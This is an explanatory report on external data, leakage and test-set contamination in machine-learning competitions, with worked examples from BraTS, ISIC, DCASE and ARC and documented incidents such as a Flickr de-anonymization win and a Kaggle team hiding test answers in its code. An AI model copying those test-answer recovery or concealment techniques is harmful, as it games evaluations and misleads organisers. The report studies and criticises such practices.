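# External data and data leakage in machine-learning competitions

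## How a machine-learning competition works and what counts as external data

In a machine-learning competition, teams build systems for the same task and the organisers score every system on the same test data. Researchers also call this a challenge or a shared task. The definition in *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues, 2025) also requires that the teams work independently, in parallel and within a fixed period. The paper draws on experience at Kaggle, a company that hosts such competitions.

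The organisers normally give every team the same training data, but many teams add scans from another hospital, text from the web, data from earlier editions of the contest, or a model trained by someone else. A higher score may then come from a better method, more data, or unnoticed copies of test cases in the added material.

### From training data to final ranking

Brain tumour segmentation is a convenient example. It means outlining a tumour and its parts on a magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scan. Clinicians use the outlines to plan surgery and radiotherapy and to track the tumour over time, but drawing them by hand is slow, and two readers rarely draw exactly the same outline. The best-known contest on the task is the Brain Tumor Segmentation challenge (BraTS), which began in 2012 with ten teams and had more than 1,000 by 2021.

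The first task of the 2025 edition concerned glioma, the most common malignant tumour that starts in the adult brain. The organisers planned for about 4,000 cases, each a set of four kinds of MRI scan from one patient at one point in time. They assigned 2,800 cases to training, 400 to validation and 800 to the final test.

The provided data are the training cases that the organisers give to every team. Each case comes with a reference outline. An annotator draws the outline, often by correcting a program's first attempt, and an experienced neuroradiologist approves it. Each team trains its system to reproduce these outlines.

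Teams receive the validation scans without the outlines. They may repeatedly run their systems on these scans and upload the results to a server, which returns the scores. Many competitions publish such scores as a public leaderboard, a ranking that everyone can see during the contest. On Kaggle, the organisers compute this ranking on one part of the test data and keep the rest for the final scoring.

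A team could also test its system on training cases it has set aside, but the result can overstate how well the system performs. *Assessing nnU-Net Generalization across Brain Tumor Populations in BraTS-GoAT 2026* (Kirscher, Metzger and colleagues, 2026) describes an entry to a BraTS task on generalising across tumour types. The team used nnU-Net, a standard segmentation program that configures itself to whatever dataset it receives. One of their models averaged 0.906 on held-back training cases and 0.831 on the official validation cases, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The official cases included children's tumours and patients from sub-Saharan Africa, groups missing from the labelled training data, so the organisers probably intended some of the drop. Kirscher and colleagues also warn that the two figures came from different scoring software.

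Teams also use feedback from the validation server to make choices, which can inflate their scores on it. In the same task, Grande, Alves and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Brain Tumor Segmentation with Self-Training and Tumor-Aware Deformations*, tested how many machine-labelled cases to add to their training set. They submitted versions with a quarter, half, three quarters and all of them, and kept the three-quarters version because it scored best, at 82.1 out of 100 against 80.9 to 81.7 for the others. This is a sensible way to build a system, but the winning score is partly due to luck on those particular cases, and the effect of luck can grow as a team tries more versions.

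This is why competitions use hidden test sets, whose answers, and often inputs, competitors never see. In BraTS, each team packs its finished system into a container, a sealed software package that runs on any suitable machine, and the organisers run it on the test scans. The 2025 plan allowed two submissions at this stage, too few for trial and error. Some of the test cases had been used in earlier editions, but the organisers had never released them.

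### How the organisers turn outlines into a rank

A competition needs a metric, a formula that turns a system's output into a number. The usual one in segmentation is the Dice coefficient. Let P be the set of voxels (the small cubes that make up a three-dimensional scan) that the system marks as tumour, and R the set inside the reference outline. Then

Dice = 2 × |P ∩ R| / (|P| + |R|)

where the bars mean "number of voxels in". Suppose the reference tumour fills 1,000 voxels, the system marks 900, and 800 of these coincide. Dice is 1,600 / 1,900, or about 0.84. A perfect match gives 1 and a complete miss 0.

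BraTS computes Dice separately for each lesion, so missing a small tumour lowers the score even if the system outlines a large one well. It also measures how closely the predicted surface matches the reference surface, within a small tolerance. A system that crashes on a case gets the worst possible value for it. In *A Simple yet Effective Framework for Pre-treatment and Post-treatment Glioma Segmentation*, Qu, Chen and colleagues (2026), who took second place in the 2025 glioma task, report test scores of 0.87 for the whole tumour and 0.79 for the part that takes up contrast dye.

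Under the 2025 plan, the organisers average each metric over the test cases, rank the teams on each average, and add up the ranks. The lowest total wins. The organisers then shuffle the ranks between pairs of teams 500,000 times to see how often chance would produce a gap as large as the real one, and they group teams they cannot tell apart into tiers. This last step matters because ranks ignore margins, so a team that leads on a metric by 0.001 gains as much as one that leads by 0.05.

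### Awarding a prize and comparing methods

Organisers use the final ranking to award a prize, and researchers use it as evidence about which method is better.

A prize is awarded fairly if everyone knew the rules beforehand and the organisers applied them evenly. If the rules let teams bring their own data, a team that wins because it has access to a large hospital archive has still won fairly.

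The second use is more demanding because it requires a like-for-like comparison, in which the methods are trained on the same data. Suppose one team trains method X on the 2,800 provided cases and scores 0.87, while another trains method Y on those cases plus 3,000 scans from its own hospital and scores 0.88. The second team wins, but a clinic choosing between X and Y has learned very little, since X might have reached 0.89 with the same extra scans.

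In *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2022) make a related distinction between modelling contests, where the aim is to predict better on a fixed dataset made by a third party, and two other kinds of work: research on widely applicable methods, and science that uses a model's performance as evidence for a claim. Citing a contest result to show that one method beats another takes it out of the first category.

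Organisers often want both to solve a problem and to compare methods fairly. HECKTOR, a competition on head and neck tumours, withholds its prizes from entries that used additional data, public or private, because its organisers "want to compare models trained on the same data". They will still score such an entry on request and welcome a paper about it. BraTS lets teams add outside data, and its organisers state in their data rule that they aim both to solve the segmentation problem and to compare the methods fairly.

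The two entries from 2026 can be compared almost like for like, because Kirscher and colleagues used only the competition's data and Grande and colleagues describe training on the same official dataset. Kirscher and colleagues averaged five fairly standard models, while Grande and colleagues built a more elaborate pipeline that also used 1,138 unlabelled scans supplied by the organisers. The standard system scored higher on the validation server, with an average Dice of 83.2 against 82.4. A gap of that size does not show which approach is better, but it cannot be the result of one team having a private archive of extra scans.

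Even when teams have equal data, a ranking compares whole systems. The 2025 winner combined several models and trained them with synthetic tumours, whereas Qu and colleagues ran a single model on each case and finished just behind with similar scores. The ranking doesn't show how much the synthetic tumours contributed. Measuring that requires an ablation, an experiment that removes one component and tests the system again.

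### External data, related data and pretrained models

External data is any data used to build or run a system, other than the provided data. This includes an outside database that a system searches while it answers. Related data is external data about the same subject or task, such as another hospital's glioma scans for BraTS. Holiday photographs would also be external to BraTS, but they are unrelated to the task, and few people would expect them to help as much.

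A team can use a pretrained model to benefit from external data without handling it. The model's makers have already trained it on other data, and the team adapts it to the competition task, usually by training it further on the provided cases. The model's weights, the numbers inside it, store what it learned from the earlier data, so anyone who downloads them benefits from that data. For this reason, DEEP-PSMA's *Training Data Now Available* (2025), a notice from a competition on prostate cancer scans, rules out pretrained models along with external training data.

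Whether a scan counts as external depends on who supplied it and for which contest. BraTS built its 2025 glioma dataset from those of 2023 and 2024. One competitor, Voggenberger, asked on the forum whether an additional batch from the previous year was also allowed, and was told that teams could use all the training data from both earlier collections. Those scans were therefore provided data in 2025, but the same files would be external in a contest whose organisers had not included them.

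### Two meanings of "augmentation"

Ordinary augmentation transforms the provided examples, so it adds no new patients to the training set. The program flips, rotates or blurs a scan, or changes its brightness, and the system trains on the altered copies as well as the originals. Kirscher and colleagues used nnU-Net's standard transformations, which include mirroring, added noise and simulated low resolution. Grande and colleagues deformed the tumour itself, shrinking it to as little as 0.65 times its size or enlarging it to as much as 1.45 times, without changing the surrounding anatomy.

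External augmentation adds external data from new patients to the training set. A paper that reports a gain "from data augmentation" could mean this or ordinary augmentation, which only transforms the existing training data. Only ordinary augmentation keeps the results comparable with other teams'.

Synthetic examples can count as either provided or external data, depending on what their generator was trained on. *On-the-Fly Data Augmentation for Brain Tumor Segmentation* (2025) describes the winning glioma entry of 2025, which used a neural network called GliGAN to generate artificial tumours and insert them into scans during training. If such a generator was trained only on the provided scans, its output is a reworking of provided data. If it was trained beforehand on data from other patients, it is a pretrained model that brings information from those patients into the system.

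### Leakage, overlap and contamination

*Leakage in Data Mining* (Kaufman and colleagues, 2012) gives the standard account of leakage. It defines leakage as the introduction of information about the target, the thing to be predicted, that "should not be legitimately available to mine from". Information can be present in a dataset and still be illegitimate for the prediction at hand, which is why Kaufman and colleagues begin by asking the modeller to state the goal explicitly.

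Sculley and colleagues give the example of some medical image sets that contain photographs of skin on which somebody has drawn a circle around a worrying lesion. A system that learns to detect the circle will score well, but the circle records a judgement that a person had already made. A photograph of a new patient whom nobody has examined will have no circle, so the system will lack the cue it relies on. If the goal were to find photographs that a doctor had already marked, the circle would be legitimate evidence.

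Kaufman and colleagues also describe leakage from available external sources, which is specific to competitions. A bank forecasting next year's defaults is predicting something that hasn't happened yet, but in a competition the answers usually exist already, because the organisers need them for scoring, and a copy may be public. *Link Prediction by De-anonymization* (Narayanan, Shi and Rubinstein, 2011) describes a 2011 contest on predicting links in a social network, in which the team recovered much of the test set by matching it to their own crawl of the photo-sharing site it came from.

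The report uses three words for neighbouring problems.

Leakage in a competition is a system's use of information about the test answers that it should not have had, and it can happen without outside data. Sculley and colleagues describe a Kaggle contest on detecting signals from extraterrestrial life in which the organisers had processed the files in order of class and left the timestamps in place, so competitors could work out each file's class from the time it was saved.

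Overlap means that test cases, or near copies of them, are present in the data a system was trained on. For example, a hospital might put its tumour scans in a public archive and also send some of them to the organisers, who place them in the hidden test set. A team that uses the archive in good faith would then be training on test cases. Near copies are harder to spot. BraTS counts one patient at one time as a case, so a patient scanned before and after surgery can supply two cases, and a careless split can put one in the training set and the other in the test set. Qu et al. and Grande et al. both guarded against this in their own experiments by keeping all of a patient's scans on the same side of the split. Overlap need not lead to leakage, because the archive may hold the scans without the outlines that the team has to predict.

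Contamination is overlap between a competition's test data and the training data of a large pretrained model. A language model trained on much of the web may have been trained on the competition's test file too. Sculley and colleagues report that every major language model they had tested contained detailed information about the contents of standard Kaggle test datasets. A team that builds on such a model may inherit test answers without collecting any data itself, and it can rarely check, because it is hard to find out what the model was trained on.

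External data is not in itself leakage. A team might train its system on 500 glioma scans from a hospital that contributed nothing to the test set. Those scans contain no test answers, and training on them may well make the system better at outlining tumours in real patients. If the rules permit external data, the team's advantage is legitimate, but its score cannot show that its method is better than that of a rival without the scans.

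## How external data gets into a system and what it does to the score

External data can enter a system when a team collects training examples, when it picks a model to start from, or when the trained system answers test questions. Some of these routes only give the system more to learn from, but others can also bring in test cases, often without the team noticing.

### Related labelled datasets

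A team that wants more training examples usually looks first for a labelled dataset on the same subject. The International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC) runs contests on photographs of skin lesions, and in 2017 it allowed teams to use outside images. One task was to separate melanoma, a dangerous cancer, from all other lesions, and to do the same for seborrheic keratosis, a harmless growth. *Image Classification of Melanoma, Nevus and Seborrheic Keratosis by Deep Neural Network* (Matsunaga, Hamada and colleagues, 2017) describes an entry that added 1,444 images from ISIC's public archive to the 2,000 provided. The extra images more than doubled the number of melanomas, from 374 to 783.

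The team measured performance by AUC (area under the ROC curve), the chance that the system scores a randomly chosen positive case higher than a randomly chosen negative one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. In cross-validation, where a team repeatedly trains on part of its data and tests on the rest, the extra images raised AUC from 0.981 to 0.992 for keratosis and from 0.896 to 0.899 for melanoma. Keratosis gained more even though the archive supplied only 66 examples of it, perhaps because the added moles and melanomas served as negative examples. The team gives no margin of error, and the melanoma gain of 0.003 could easily be noise.

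Related datasets can also overlap with a contest's data if both draw on the same source. In *training and evaluation limitation*, a forum thread for the SportsMOT contest on tracking athletes in video, icj_track (2022) asked whether footage from another dataset, SoccerNet, might overlap with the contest's own. The organisers answered that their clips came from videos in a third dataset, MultiSports. The competitor still had to find out whether SoccerNet and MultiSports shared any matches.

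### Earlier editions of the same competition

Data from an earlier edition of a competition usually suits the task very well, because the same organisers collected it for nearly the same purpose. *Identifying Melanoma Images using EfficientNet Ensemble* (Ha, Liu and Liu, 2020) describes the winning entry in ISIC's 2020 contest, which drew more than 3,300 teams. The 2020 training set had about 33,000 images, but only 1.76% of them showed melanoma. The winners added about 25,000 images from 2018 and 2019, 17.85% of which showed melanoma. This increased the number of melanoma images from roughly 580 to about 5,000.

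They wanted the older images partly for their own testing, since AUC varies a lot when there are so few positive cases. Their final system reached 0.949 on the hidden test set. They don't report results for a version trained without the older images, so nobody can tell how much those images contributed to the score.

Organisers also reuse images from one year to the next. *Analysis of the ISIC image datasets* (Cassidy, Kendrick and colleagues, 2022) compared the releases from 2016 to 2020 and found that 594 of the 600 test images from 2017 reappear in the 2019 training set. The copies are smaller than the originals, so a program that looks for identical files would miss them. Anyone who trains on the 2019 set and reports a score on the 2017 test set is testing almost entirely on training images. The 2020 winners did not have this problem, because the copies come from the 2016 and 2017 contests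 and none come from the 2020 test set.

### A public archive that also supplied the test cases

Sometimes the organisers and the competitors collect data from the same place. In 2024, DCASE, a yearly set of competitions on recognising sounds, had a task in which teams built systems to describe an audio clip in one sentence. All the clips in the task's dataset, Clotho, came from Freesound, a website where people share recordings. Several popular training collections, including WavCaps, also contain Freesound recordings, so a team could download WavCaps and get some of the test clips without knowing it.

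The organisers published a list of Freesound recordings for teams to exclude. A "data leak" column in the results table marks teams that used Freesound data without applying the list. Two of the eleven teams are marked, and they finished third and sixth. The mark does not show how many test clips those teams trained on or whether the clips helped.

The next year, DCASE ran a related task, finding a clip that matches a written description. Its *Language-Based Audio Retrieval* page gives a longer list and also applies it to pretraining.

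Requiring external data to be public before a contest begins does not stop it from containing the test data. A 2020 contest to predict how often people would share tweets about COVID-19 allowed any dataset that met this requirement. In *To clarify the rules regarding additional data*, myaunraitau (2020) pointed out that such a dataset could contain the test tweets, and the organisers then revised their terms.

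The data for BraTS, the brain tumour contest, also includes public scans. The University of Pennsylvania's *Multimodal Brain Tumor Segmentation Challenge 2020* (2020) page lists 243 from The Cancer Imaging Archive and matches the contest's file names to the archive's, so that teams can recognise scans they already have.

### Pretrained models

Almost every entry described so far started from a pretrained model. Ha and colleagues, for instance, began with networks already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled everyday photographs.

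The data added this way is easy to overlook. In the 2024 DCASE results, the fourth-placed team lists Clotho as its only training dataset, but it trained only 27 million of its system's roughly 6.85 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). The rest had already been trained, nearly all of them in Llama 2, a language model trained on a vast amount of text.

A pretrained model can also introduce overlap between training and test data. *CoNeTTE* (2023) reports that the recordings in AudioCaps, another dataset of described sounds, come from the training part of a larger collection called AudioSet. Existing captioning systems all used components pretrained on AudioSet, so the pretraining data included AudioCaps test recordings. *CoNeTTE* compared components with and without this overlap and found a relatively small difference in captioning performance. One likely reason is that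 AudioSet labels its recordings with sound categories, whereas the test requires full sentences.

Some organisers restrict the use of pretrained models. SynthRAD2023, a contest on generating artificial CT scans for planning radiotherapy, barred them from training because, in the words of its organiser Matteo, they "may introduce an optimistic bias". He allowed a competitor to use one to prepare the scans, for example by marking out body regions or aligning images. This still brings in external data, in the form of information from other patients, but it probably matters less there than in the part of the system that generates the artificial scans.

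### Labels predicted by a model

A team with many unlabeled recordings or images can run a model on them, treat its predictions as correct labels, and train on the newly labeled data. Researchers call these predictions pseudo-labels.

In BirdCLEF 2024, a contest to identify Indian birds by sound, the organisers supplied unlabelled field recordings similar to the hidden test set. Miyaguchi, Cheung and colleagues (2024) labelled these recordings with a bird classifier made by Google, as they describe in *Transfer Learning with Pseudo Multi-Label Birdcall Classification for DS@GT BirdCLEF 2024*. The team added no recordings of its own, but it still used external data because the labels depended on what Google's model had learned from other recordings.

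In the same contest, Lasseck repeated the labelling over several rounds and reports in *Improving Bird Recognition using Pseudo-Labeled Recordings from the Target Location* that it improved the system significantly. Training on recordings from the target location reduced the mismatch between the training clips and the test recordings. A gain like this can come entirely from provided data if the labelling model was trained only on that data.

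The reverse is also possible, where the videos are external but most of the label information is not. In the SportsMOT thread, icj_track asked about collecting unlabelled sports videos from the web and labelling them with a detector trained on the contest's own data, and the organisers left that choice to the teams. Such a collection could include test videos, but the team would not obtain the test answers from them because the labels would be the detector's guesses.

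### Synthetic data from a stronger model

Teams can also ask a stronger model to write training examples. The second Progress Prize of the AI Mathematical Olympiad (AIMO-2) was a Kaggle contest with 50 difficult problems, and the winning entry solved 34 of them. Moshkov, Hanley and colleagues (2025), in *AIMO-2 Winning Solution*, explain how the winners built their training set:

1. They extracted problems from an online mathematics forum and ended up with 540,000 of them.
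2. They asked two existing reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, to solve each problem, with up to 32 attempts per problem.
3. They discarded attempts that missed the expected answer, which reduced 5.2 million solutions to 3.2 million. If the forum gave no answer, they took the most common one among the attempts as correct.

They then trained smaller models on these solutions, and the winning entry used an intermediate version of one with 14 billion parameters. Training this way can give a small model considerable benefit from the data and computing power used to train the larger one.

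Overlap with the test can come from the forum or from the stronger model, which may reproduce a test question it memorised in its own training. In AIMO-2 the risk was low because nobody had published the 50 problems online. The team also removed about 10,000 forum problems that closely resembled questions in well-known mathematics tests. This mainly protects the scores they report on those other tests.

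### Training on the test inputs

Some systems continue training after they have received the test cases. The best-known example comes from ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles that each follow a different rule. Each puzzle shows a few solved pairs of coloured grids, typically three, and then one more grid to solve. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) credits the top scores in the 2024 and 2025 contests to test-time training, in which the model is trained again on each test puzzle.

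*Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (2026) describes the method of the ARChitects, the 2024 winners. They first trained a language model to write grids as text. For each test puzzle, their system trained the model further on that puzzle's solved pairs, generated several candidate answers, and ranked them by the probability the model assigned to each when the puzzle was rotated or reflected.

Training on part of each test puzzle adds data, but every entry receives the same puzzles, so no team gains material that its rivals lack. The system does this by design, and the answer to the final grid stays hidden. Because the system repeats the training for each new puzzle, the benefit carries over to puzzles outside the contest.

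If a team trained once on the whole batch of unlabelled test inputs and then kept the system fixed, the system might fit that batch unusually well, and the score would overstate how well it does on the next batch. DCASE forbids teams to train on the evaluation data or to use statistics about it when making decisions.

### Looking things up while the system runs

A system with internet access can fetch external data during a test. If the answers are online, a search may return them, even if the team trained only on the provided data.

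*Diverse Inference and Verification for Advanced Reasoning* (2025) reports experiments on International Mathematical Olympiad problems, whose solutions are public. The researchers did not use OpenAI's web-connected Deep Research tool on existing problems, because it could find those solutions. They used it only to write new problems for later training. In ARC Prize 2025, Kaggle ran every entry offline to prevent leakage, according to *ARC-AGI-2* (2025).

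A successful search for an answer is leakage without overlap, since the training data may contain no test data. But it raises the score in much the same way as overlap does.

### An AI agent's notes from past competitions

AI agents can now attempt Kaggle competitions by writing, running and revising code, and some keep notes on what worked elsewhere. *Assembling Insights for Agentic Machine Learning Engineering Systems* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how much such notes help. One agent read the top solutions to 148 past Kaggle competitions and wrote down the lessons. A second agent then attempted 12 other competitions, with and without the notes, six times each. The notes raised its average score from 0.302 to 0.676, on a scale from the worst to the best result in the main runs on each task.

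One of the 12 tasks was to forecast how much electricity Estonian customers with solar panels would produce and use. The latest figures reached the system two days late. In one run without notes, the agent built a model that relied on figures it would not yet have, and the model did badly on the test. With the notes, which included a general warning about delayed data, the average error across runs fell from 228 to 64.8. None of the closely related competitions used to write the notes involved energy.

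The notes contain no training examples, but they are still external data because they summarize what other people learned from other datasets. They also directly affect the choice of method, so method and data are harder to tell apart here than on any other route.

An AI agent's notes can include the winning solution to the competition it is being tested on, and removing that competition by name may not be enough. Jin and colleagues point out that a prize-winning program from the second AIMO contest reuses code from the winner of the first, so an agent with notes on the second would have an unfair advantage if tested on the first. In their experiment, they left out every competition that could have drawn on one of the 12 test tasks. Anyone who later retests AI agents has to deal with the same problem.

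### Splitting a reported lead into method, data and overlap

Suppose team A trains on the provided data and external data, team B trains on the provided data alone, and A reports the higher score. We can use simple algebra to split A's lead into its three possible sources.

Let S(m, d) be the expected score of method m, after training on data d, on test cases free of overlap. Let P be the provided data and E the external data. Let q be the share of test cases that also appear in E, and g the average number of points A gains on those cases because it trained on them.

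On the clean part of the test set, A can expect S(A, P+E). On the overlapping part, it can expect g points more. Its reported score is therefore

(1 − q) × S(A, P+E) + q × [S(A, P+E) + g] = S(A, P+E) + q × g

B can expect S(B, P). Subtract this from A's score, then add and subtract S(A, P), the score A would have had without the external data. The reported difference becomes

[S(A, P) − S(B, P)] + [S(A, P+E) − S(A, P)] + q × g

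The method term, S(A, P) − S(B, P), compares the two methods on the same data. The data term, S(A, P+E) − S(A, P), measures how much A legitimately gains from more training data. The overlap term, q × g, measures how much A gains from having trained on test cases.

In an example with invented numbers, system A would score 80 using only the provided data, and system B scores 81. The external data improves A by 1.5 points. It also contains copies of 10% of the test cases, and A scores 10 points higher on those cases than it would without the copies.

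| Part of A's lead | Calculation | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Method | 80 − 81 | −1.0 |
| Data | 81.5 − 80 | +1.5 |
| Overlap | 10% × 10 | +1.0 |
| Reported lead | 82.5 − 81 | +1.5 |

A wins with a reported score of 82.5, 1.5 points above B, although B is the better method on equal data. A would still lead by half a point if the overlap were removed.

The formula is exact for a metric that averages over test cases, as the Dice score usually does, but only approximate for AUC, which compares pairs of cases. It assumes that the overlapping cases are otherwise about as hard as the rest. It also gives an expected score, and any single result can differ from that by chance. In the DCASE captioning task, the organisers' 95% confidence intervals extend about 0.01 either side of each team's score, which is larger than many of the gaps between neighbouring teams.

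### When the better method depends on the data

The breakdown measures the data term with A's method. B might gain more from the same external data, or less. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that B would gain 3 points where A gains 1.5. On clean test cases the scores would be:

| | Provided data only | Provided and external data |
|---|---|---|
| Method A | 80 | 81.5 |
| Method B | 81 | 84 |

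B is now ahead in both columns. A won the contest only because its team had data that B's team lacked. If B had trained on the same files and benefited equally from the copies, its reported score would be 85, against 82.5 for A.

The value of the data depends on the method, which statisticians call an interaction. Here the data is worth 1.5 points more to B. The size of each term therefore depends on which dataset is used to compare the methods. If they are compared on the provided data, the method term is −1 and the data term is 1.5. If they are compared on the larger dataset, the method term is −2.5 and the data term, now calculated for B, is 3. Both versions add up to the same reported lead once the overlap is included, so a claim that "the data was worth 1.5 points" is incomplete unless the method is specified.

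The external data can also reverse the ranking. If B gained only 0.2 points from it, B would score 81.2 against A's 81.5. B would then be the better choice for someone with only the provided data, and A for someone who also has the external data.

Methods differ greatly in how much they can use extra data. Chollet and colleagues describe CompressARC, which fits a tiny new network to each ARC puzzle and uses no other puzzles, so collecting more puzzles would not change its 4% score on ARC-AGI-2. The 2025 winner, NVARC, relied heavily on synthetic puzzles and scored 24%.

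External data sometimes shapes the method. Entrants in the 2020 melanoma contest only had to predict whether a lesion was malignant, but Ha and colleagues trained most of their models to predict nine diagnostic categories taken from the 2019 contest. They expected the finer categories to give the models more information. Without the 2019 images, several of those categories would have had no examples.

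### Why one score per team is not enough

A leaderboard gives one score per team, which is not enough to separate the effects of method, data and overlap. A lead of 1.5 points could come entirely from any one of these, or from the mixture in the example above, and the ranking would be the same.

In ARC Prize 2025, NVARC came first with 24.03% and the ARChitects came second with 16.53%. NVARC had built on the ARChitects' 2024 system. *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* reports that NVARC trained its model on 3.26 million augmented samples, using synthetic puzzles and three other puzzle collections. The 7.5-point gap doesn't measure the effect of the synthetic puzzles on NVARC's score, because the ARChitects had meanwhile switched to a different kind of model.

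Matsunaga and colleagues ran into the same difficulty when they tested their method on the 2016 ISIC contest. They reached an AUC of 0.874, against 0.804 for the 2016 winner, and concluded that their method was significantly better. They had carefully removed the test images from their archive data, so overlap is unlikely to explain the lead. But they also trained on extra images from the archive, so the 0.07 lead reflects both the method and the extra data, in unknown proportions.

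Even with many teams, an organiser can't easily measure the effect of external data by comparing the average scores of teams that did and didn't use it, because teams that go to the trouble of finding extra data probably also put more work into everything else. *Skin Lesion Analysis Toward Melanoma Detection* (2017), the organisers' report on the 2017 ISIC classification task, attributes the best results to combinations of several networks together with additional data. With only one score per team, the organisers could not separate the effects of the two.

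### Which measurements would separate them

To find the method term, A has to train again on the provided data alone. In 2020, BraTS let teams add public or private data only if they also reported results from the BraTS data alone and discussed any difference. A's restricted-data score can be compared directly with B's score. Subtracting that restricted-data score from A's open-data score leaves the data and overlap terms, still combined.

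The DCASE captioning task includes such a pair of results. A team from the Chinese University of Hong Kong entered one system trained on Clotho alone and another trained on Clotho and two larger collections, without excluding the listed recordings. Both scored 0.525 on the metric that decided the ranking. This is weak evidence that the extra data and any overlap had no net effect, because the system with more data was also somewhat larger, and it led by 0.495 to 0.478 on another of the contest's metrics. Even if the net effect was zero, a gain from overlap could have offset a loss from poorly matched data.

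To separate the effect of the extra data from the effect of overlap, the team removes every copy of a test case it can find from the external data, trains again, and compares the result with its restricted-data score to get the data term. Competitors usually can't do this alone, because they don't know what is in the hidden test set. The organisers have to search for matches themselves or publish a list of items to exclude, as DCASE did. They can also use the search to estimate q. To estimate g, they can score the versions trained with and without the copies on the overlapping test cases only.

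An easier method is to keep the trained system and drop the overlapping cases from the test. This can mislead, because the remaining cases may be easier or harder than the ones removed. *From benchmark to user*, an audit of an AI tool for detecting signs of mouth disease in photographs, found that 259 of 1,500 test images were near-copies of training images. The tool scored 0.7709 on the full test, 0.7719 without those images, and only 0.6602 on those images alone. The duplicated images were probably harder, since they contained about 9 labelled items each on average, against 6 in the others. The overlap may therefore have raised the tool's score on these images, even though removing them barely changed the overall result.

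Measuring the interaction requires giving B the external data too. For two methods, this means four training runs, one for each cell of the table above, preferably each repeated several times because results vary from run to run. Few teams would do this for a rival's method. Competitions come closest when the same teams enter both a restricted track and an open track.

Teams often can't get a version of a pretrained model that was trained without the test data. The *CoNeTTE* team could compare audio components trained with and without the overlapping recordings because AudioSet is a known collection, but a team that builds on a large language model can't remove a test question from the model's training data. Organisers can instead write new test cases after the model's training has ended.

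## Competitions in which external data decided or disrupted the result

Few teams run the comparisons that would separate the effects of method, data and overlap, so much of the evidence from real contests comes from incidents where someone noticed that external data had affected a ranking. Five of these incidents, from contests held between 2010 and 2020, are fairly well documented, but the newest incidents, from 2026, are harder to judge.

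### A social network matched to its public source

The IJCNN 2011 Social Network Challenge, named after a neural-network conference, ran on Kaggle for nine weeks and drew 119 teams. The organisers supplied a network of about 1.1 million people and 7.2 million links, with a random number in place of each name. The test set had 8,960 pairs of people. Half were real links the organisers had held back and half were invented, and teams had to estimate how likely each was to be real.

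During the contest, it came out on the forum that the network was taken from the photo-sharing site Flickr. Narayanan and colleagues then collected their own copy of Flickr's links. They still had to work out which number stood for which Flickr user, and they did this in three steps:

1. They compared the users with the most incoming links in each copy, since these were likely to be mostly the same people. By looking at how far the followers of any two of them overlapped, they identified ten users by eye.
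2. A program extended the matching from these ten. For each unidentified person, it looked for the Flickr user whose already identified neighbours fitted best, and each new match made the next one easier. It matched about 120,000 people this way, 99.3% of them correctly.
3. When they had identified both people in a test pair, they checked whether the link existed on Flickr.

They recovered 64.7% of the test pairs, and 95.2% of those identifications were correct. For the final entry they kept only the more certain matches, which covered 57% of the pairs. For another 18.7% they had several possible identities per person, and they answered only if every combination gave the same result. For the remaining 24.3% they used an ordinary prediction program, trained partly on the test answers they had already recovered.

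Once the team had a clear lead on the public leaderboard, it voluntarily told the organisers what it had done and offered to withdraw. The organisers accepted the method and remarked on its novelty.

The entry won with an AUC of 0.981, while the runners-up reached 0.969 by predicting links in the ordinary way. The winners' own prediction program scored only 0.953 on the whole test set, even though it had trained on some of the answers, so the Flickr data very probably decided first place. However, the winners might have built a stronger predictor if they had spent the time on that instead.

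The team led by only 0.012 even though it had looked up most of the answers, so the final scores alone gave little reason for suspicion. The lead was small partly because the pairs the team could not match were also hard to predict. The program's AUC was 0.881 on those pairs, compared with 0.935 to 0.945 on the pairs the team had set aside to check it.

### Adoption records hidden in a winning program

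PetFinder.my, a Malaysian pet adoption website, held a Kaggle contest that ended in March 2019. Teams had to predict from an animal's online profile how quickly someone would adopt it. The site planned to use the best systems to help shelters write more appealing profiles. A team called BestPetting won the $10,000 first prize with a score of 0.912 out of 1.

The animals in the test set were real, and information about what had happened to them was available online. According to Vice's *Data Science Community Rocked by Pet Adoption Contest Cheating Scandal*, the team BestPetting obtained the test answers, probably by collecting them from PetFinder.my or Kaggle. *The Problem with Accuracy*, an article from the software company DataRobot, explains that the team encoded the answers in what looked like a random identifier for each row of data. The winning program decoded the answers through layers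 of functions with generic names such as "get_dict" and "process".

Benjamin Minixhofer, an Austrian who had finished sixth while still at school, discovered this nine months after the contest closed. He had volunteered to help PetFinder.my use the winning systems, which meant working through their code.

Minixhofer calculated that without the hidden answers the entry would have scored 0.427526 and finished in about 100th place. The copied answers therefore added about 0.48 points, more than half of the winning score. The effect of copied answers is usually harder to measure directly, but these were stored separately from the trained model, so it did not need to be retrained without them.

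Vice reports that the program used a copied answer for only one animal in ten, to keep the score from looking perfect, but this does not fit the scores. If the score is roughly an average over animals, correct answers for a tenth of them would raise it from 0.43 to about 0.48, not to 0.91. Either the program used many more copied answers than that, or one of the figures is wrong. Nobody disputes the cheating itself, and the team apologised for it.

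PetFinder.my disqualified BestPetting, and Kaggle permanently banned the member it considered mainly responsible. He promised to return the prize money. Minixhofer also wanted Kaggle to make winners publish their code. The rules required an open-source licence, but a team could grant one without publishing its code.

### Public meter readings in an energy contest

ASHRAE, a professional society for heating and air-conditioning engineers, held its Great Energy Predictor III contest on Kaggle in late 2019, and 3,614 teams took part. The organisers deliberately put public data in the test set. *The ASHRAE Great Energy Predictor III competition* (Miller, Arjunan and colleagues, 2020) is the organisers' account of the contest.

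The practical problem was to measure how much energy a renovation saves. An engineer can read the meter afterward but has to estimate what the building would have used without the renovation. Teams received hourly meter readings for 2016 from 1,448 buildings at 16 sites, along with weather records for 2016 to 2018. They had to predict the readings for 2017 and 2018.

Some of the sites published their readings online. The organisers knew this and included them anyway, because they wanted a large and varied dataset and had trouble finding enough private data. They divided the readings by year and kept the public sites out of the final scoring:

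| Year | Use in the contest | Sites known to publish their readings |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Training | Included |
| 2017 | Public leaderboard | Included |
| 2018 | Final ranking | Left out |

A team could therefore copy published readings and climb the public leaderboard, but doing so could not improve its final score. The rules also let teams train on outside data if the data was free to use and they disclosed it on the forum.

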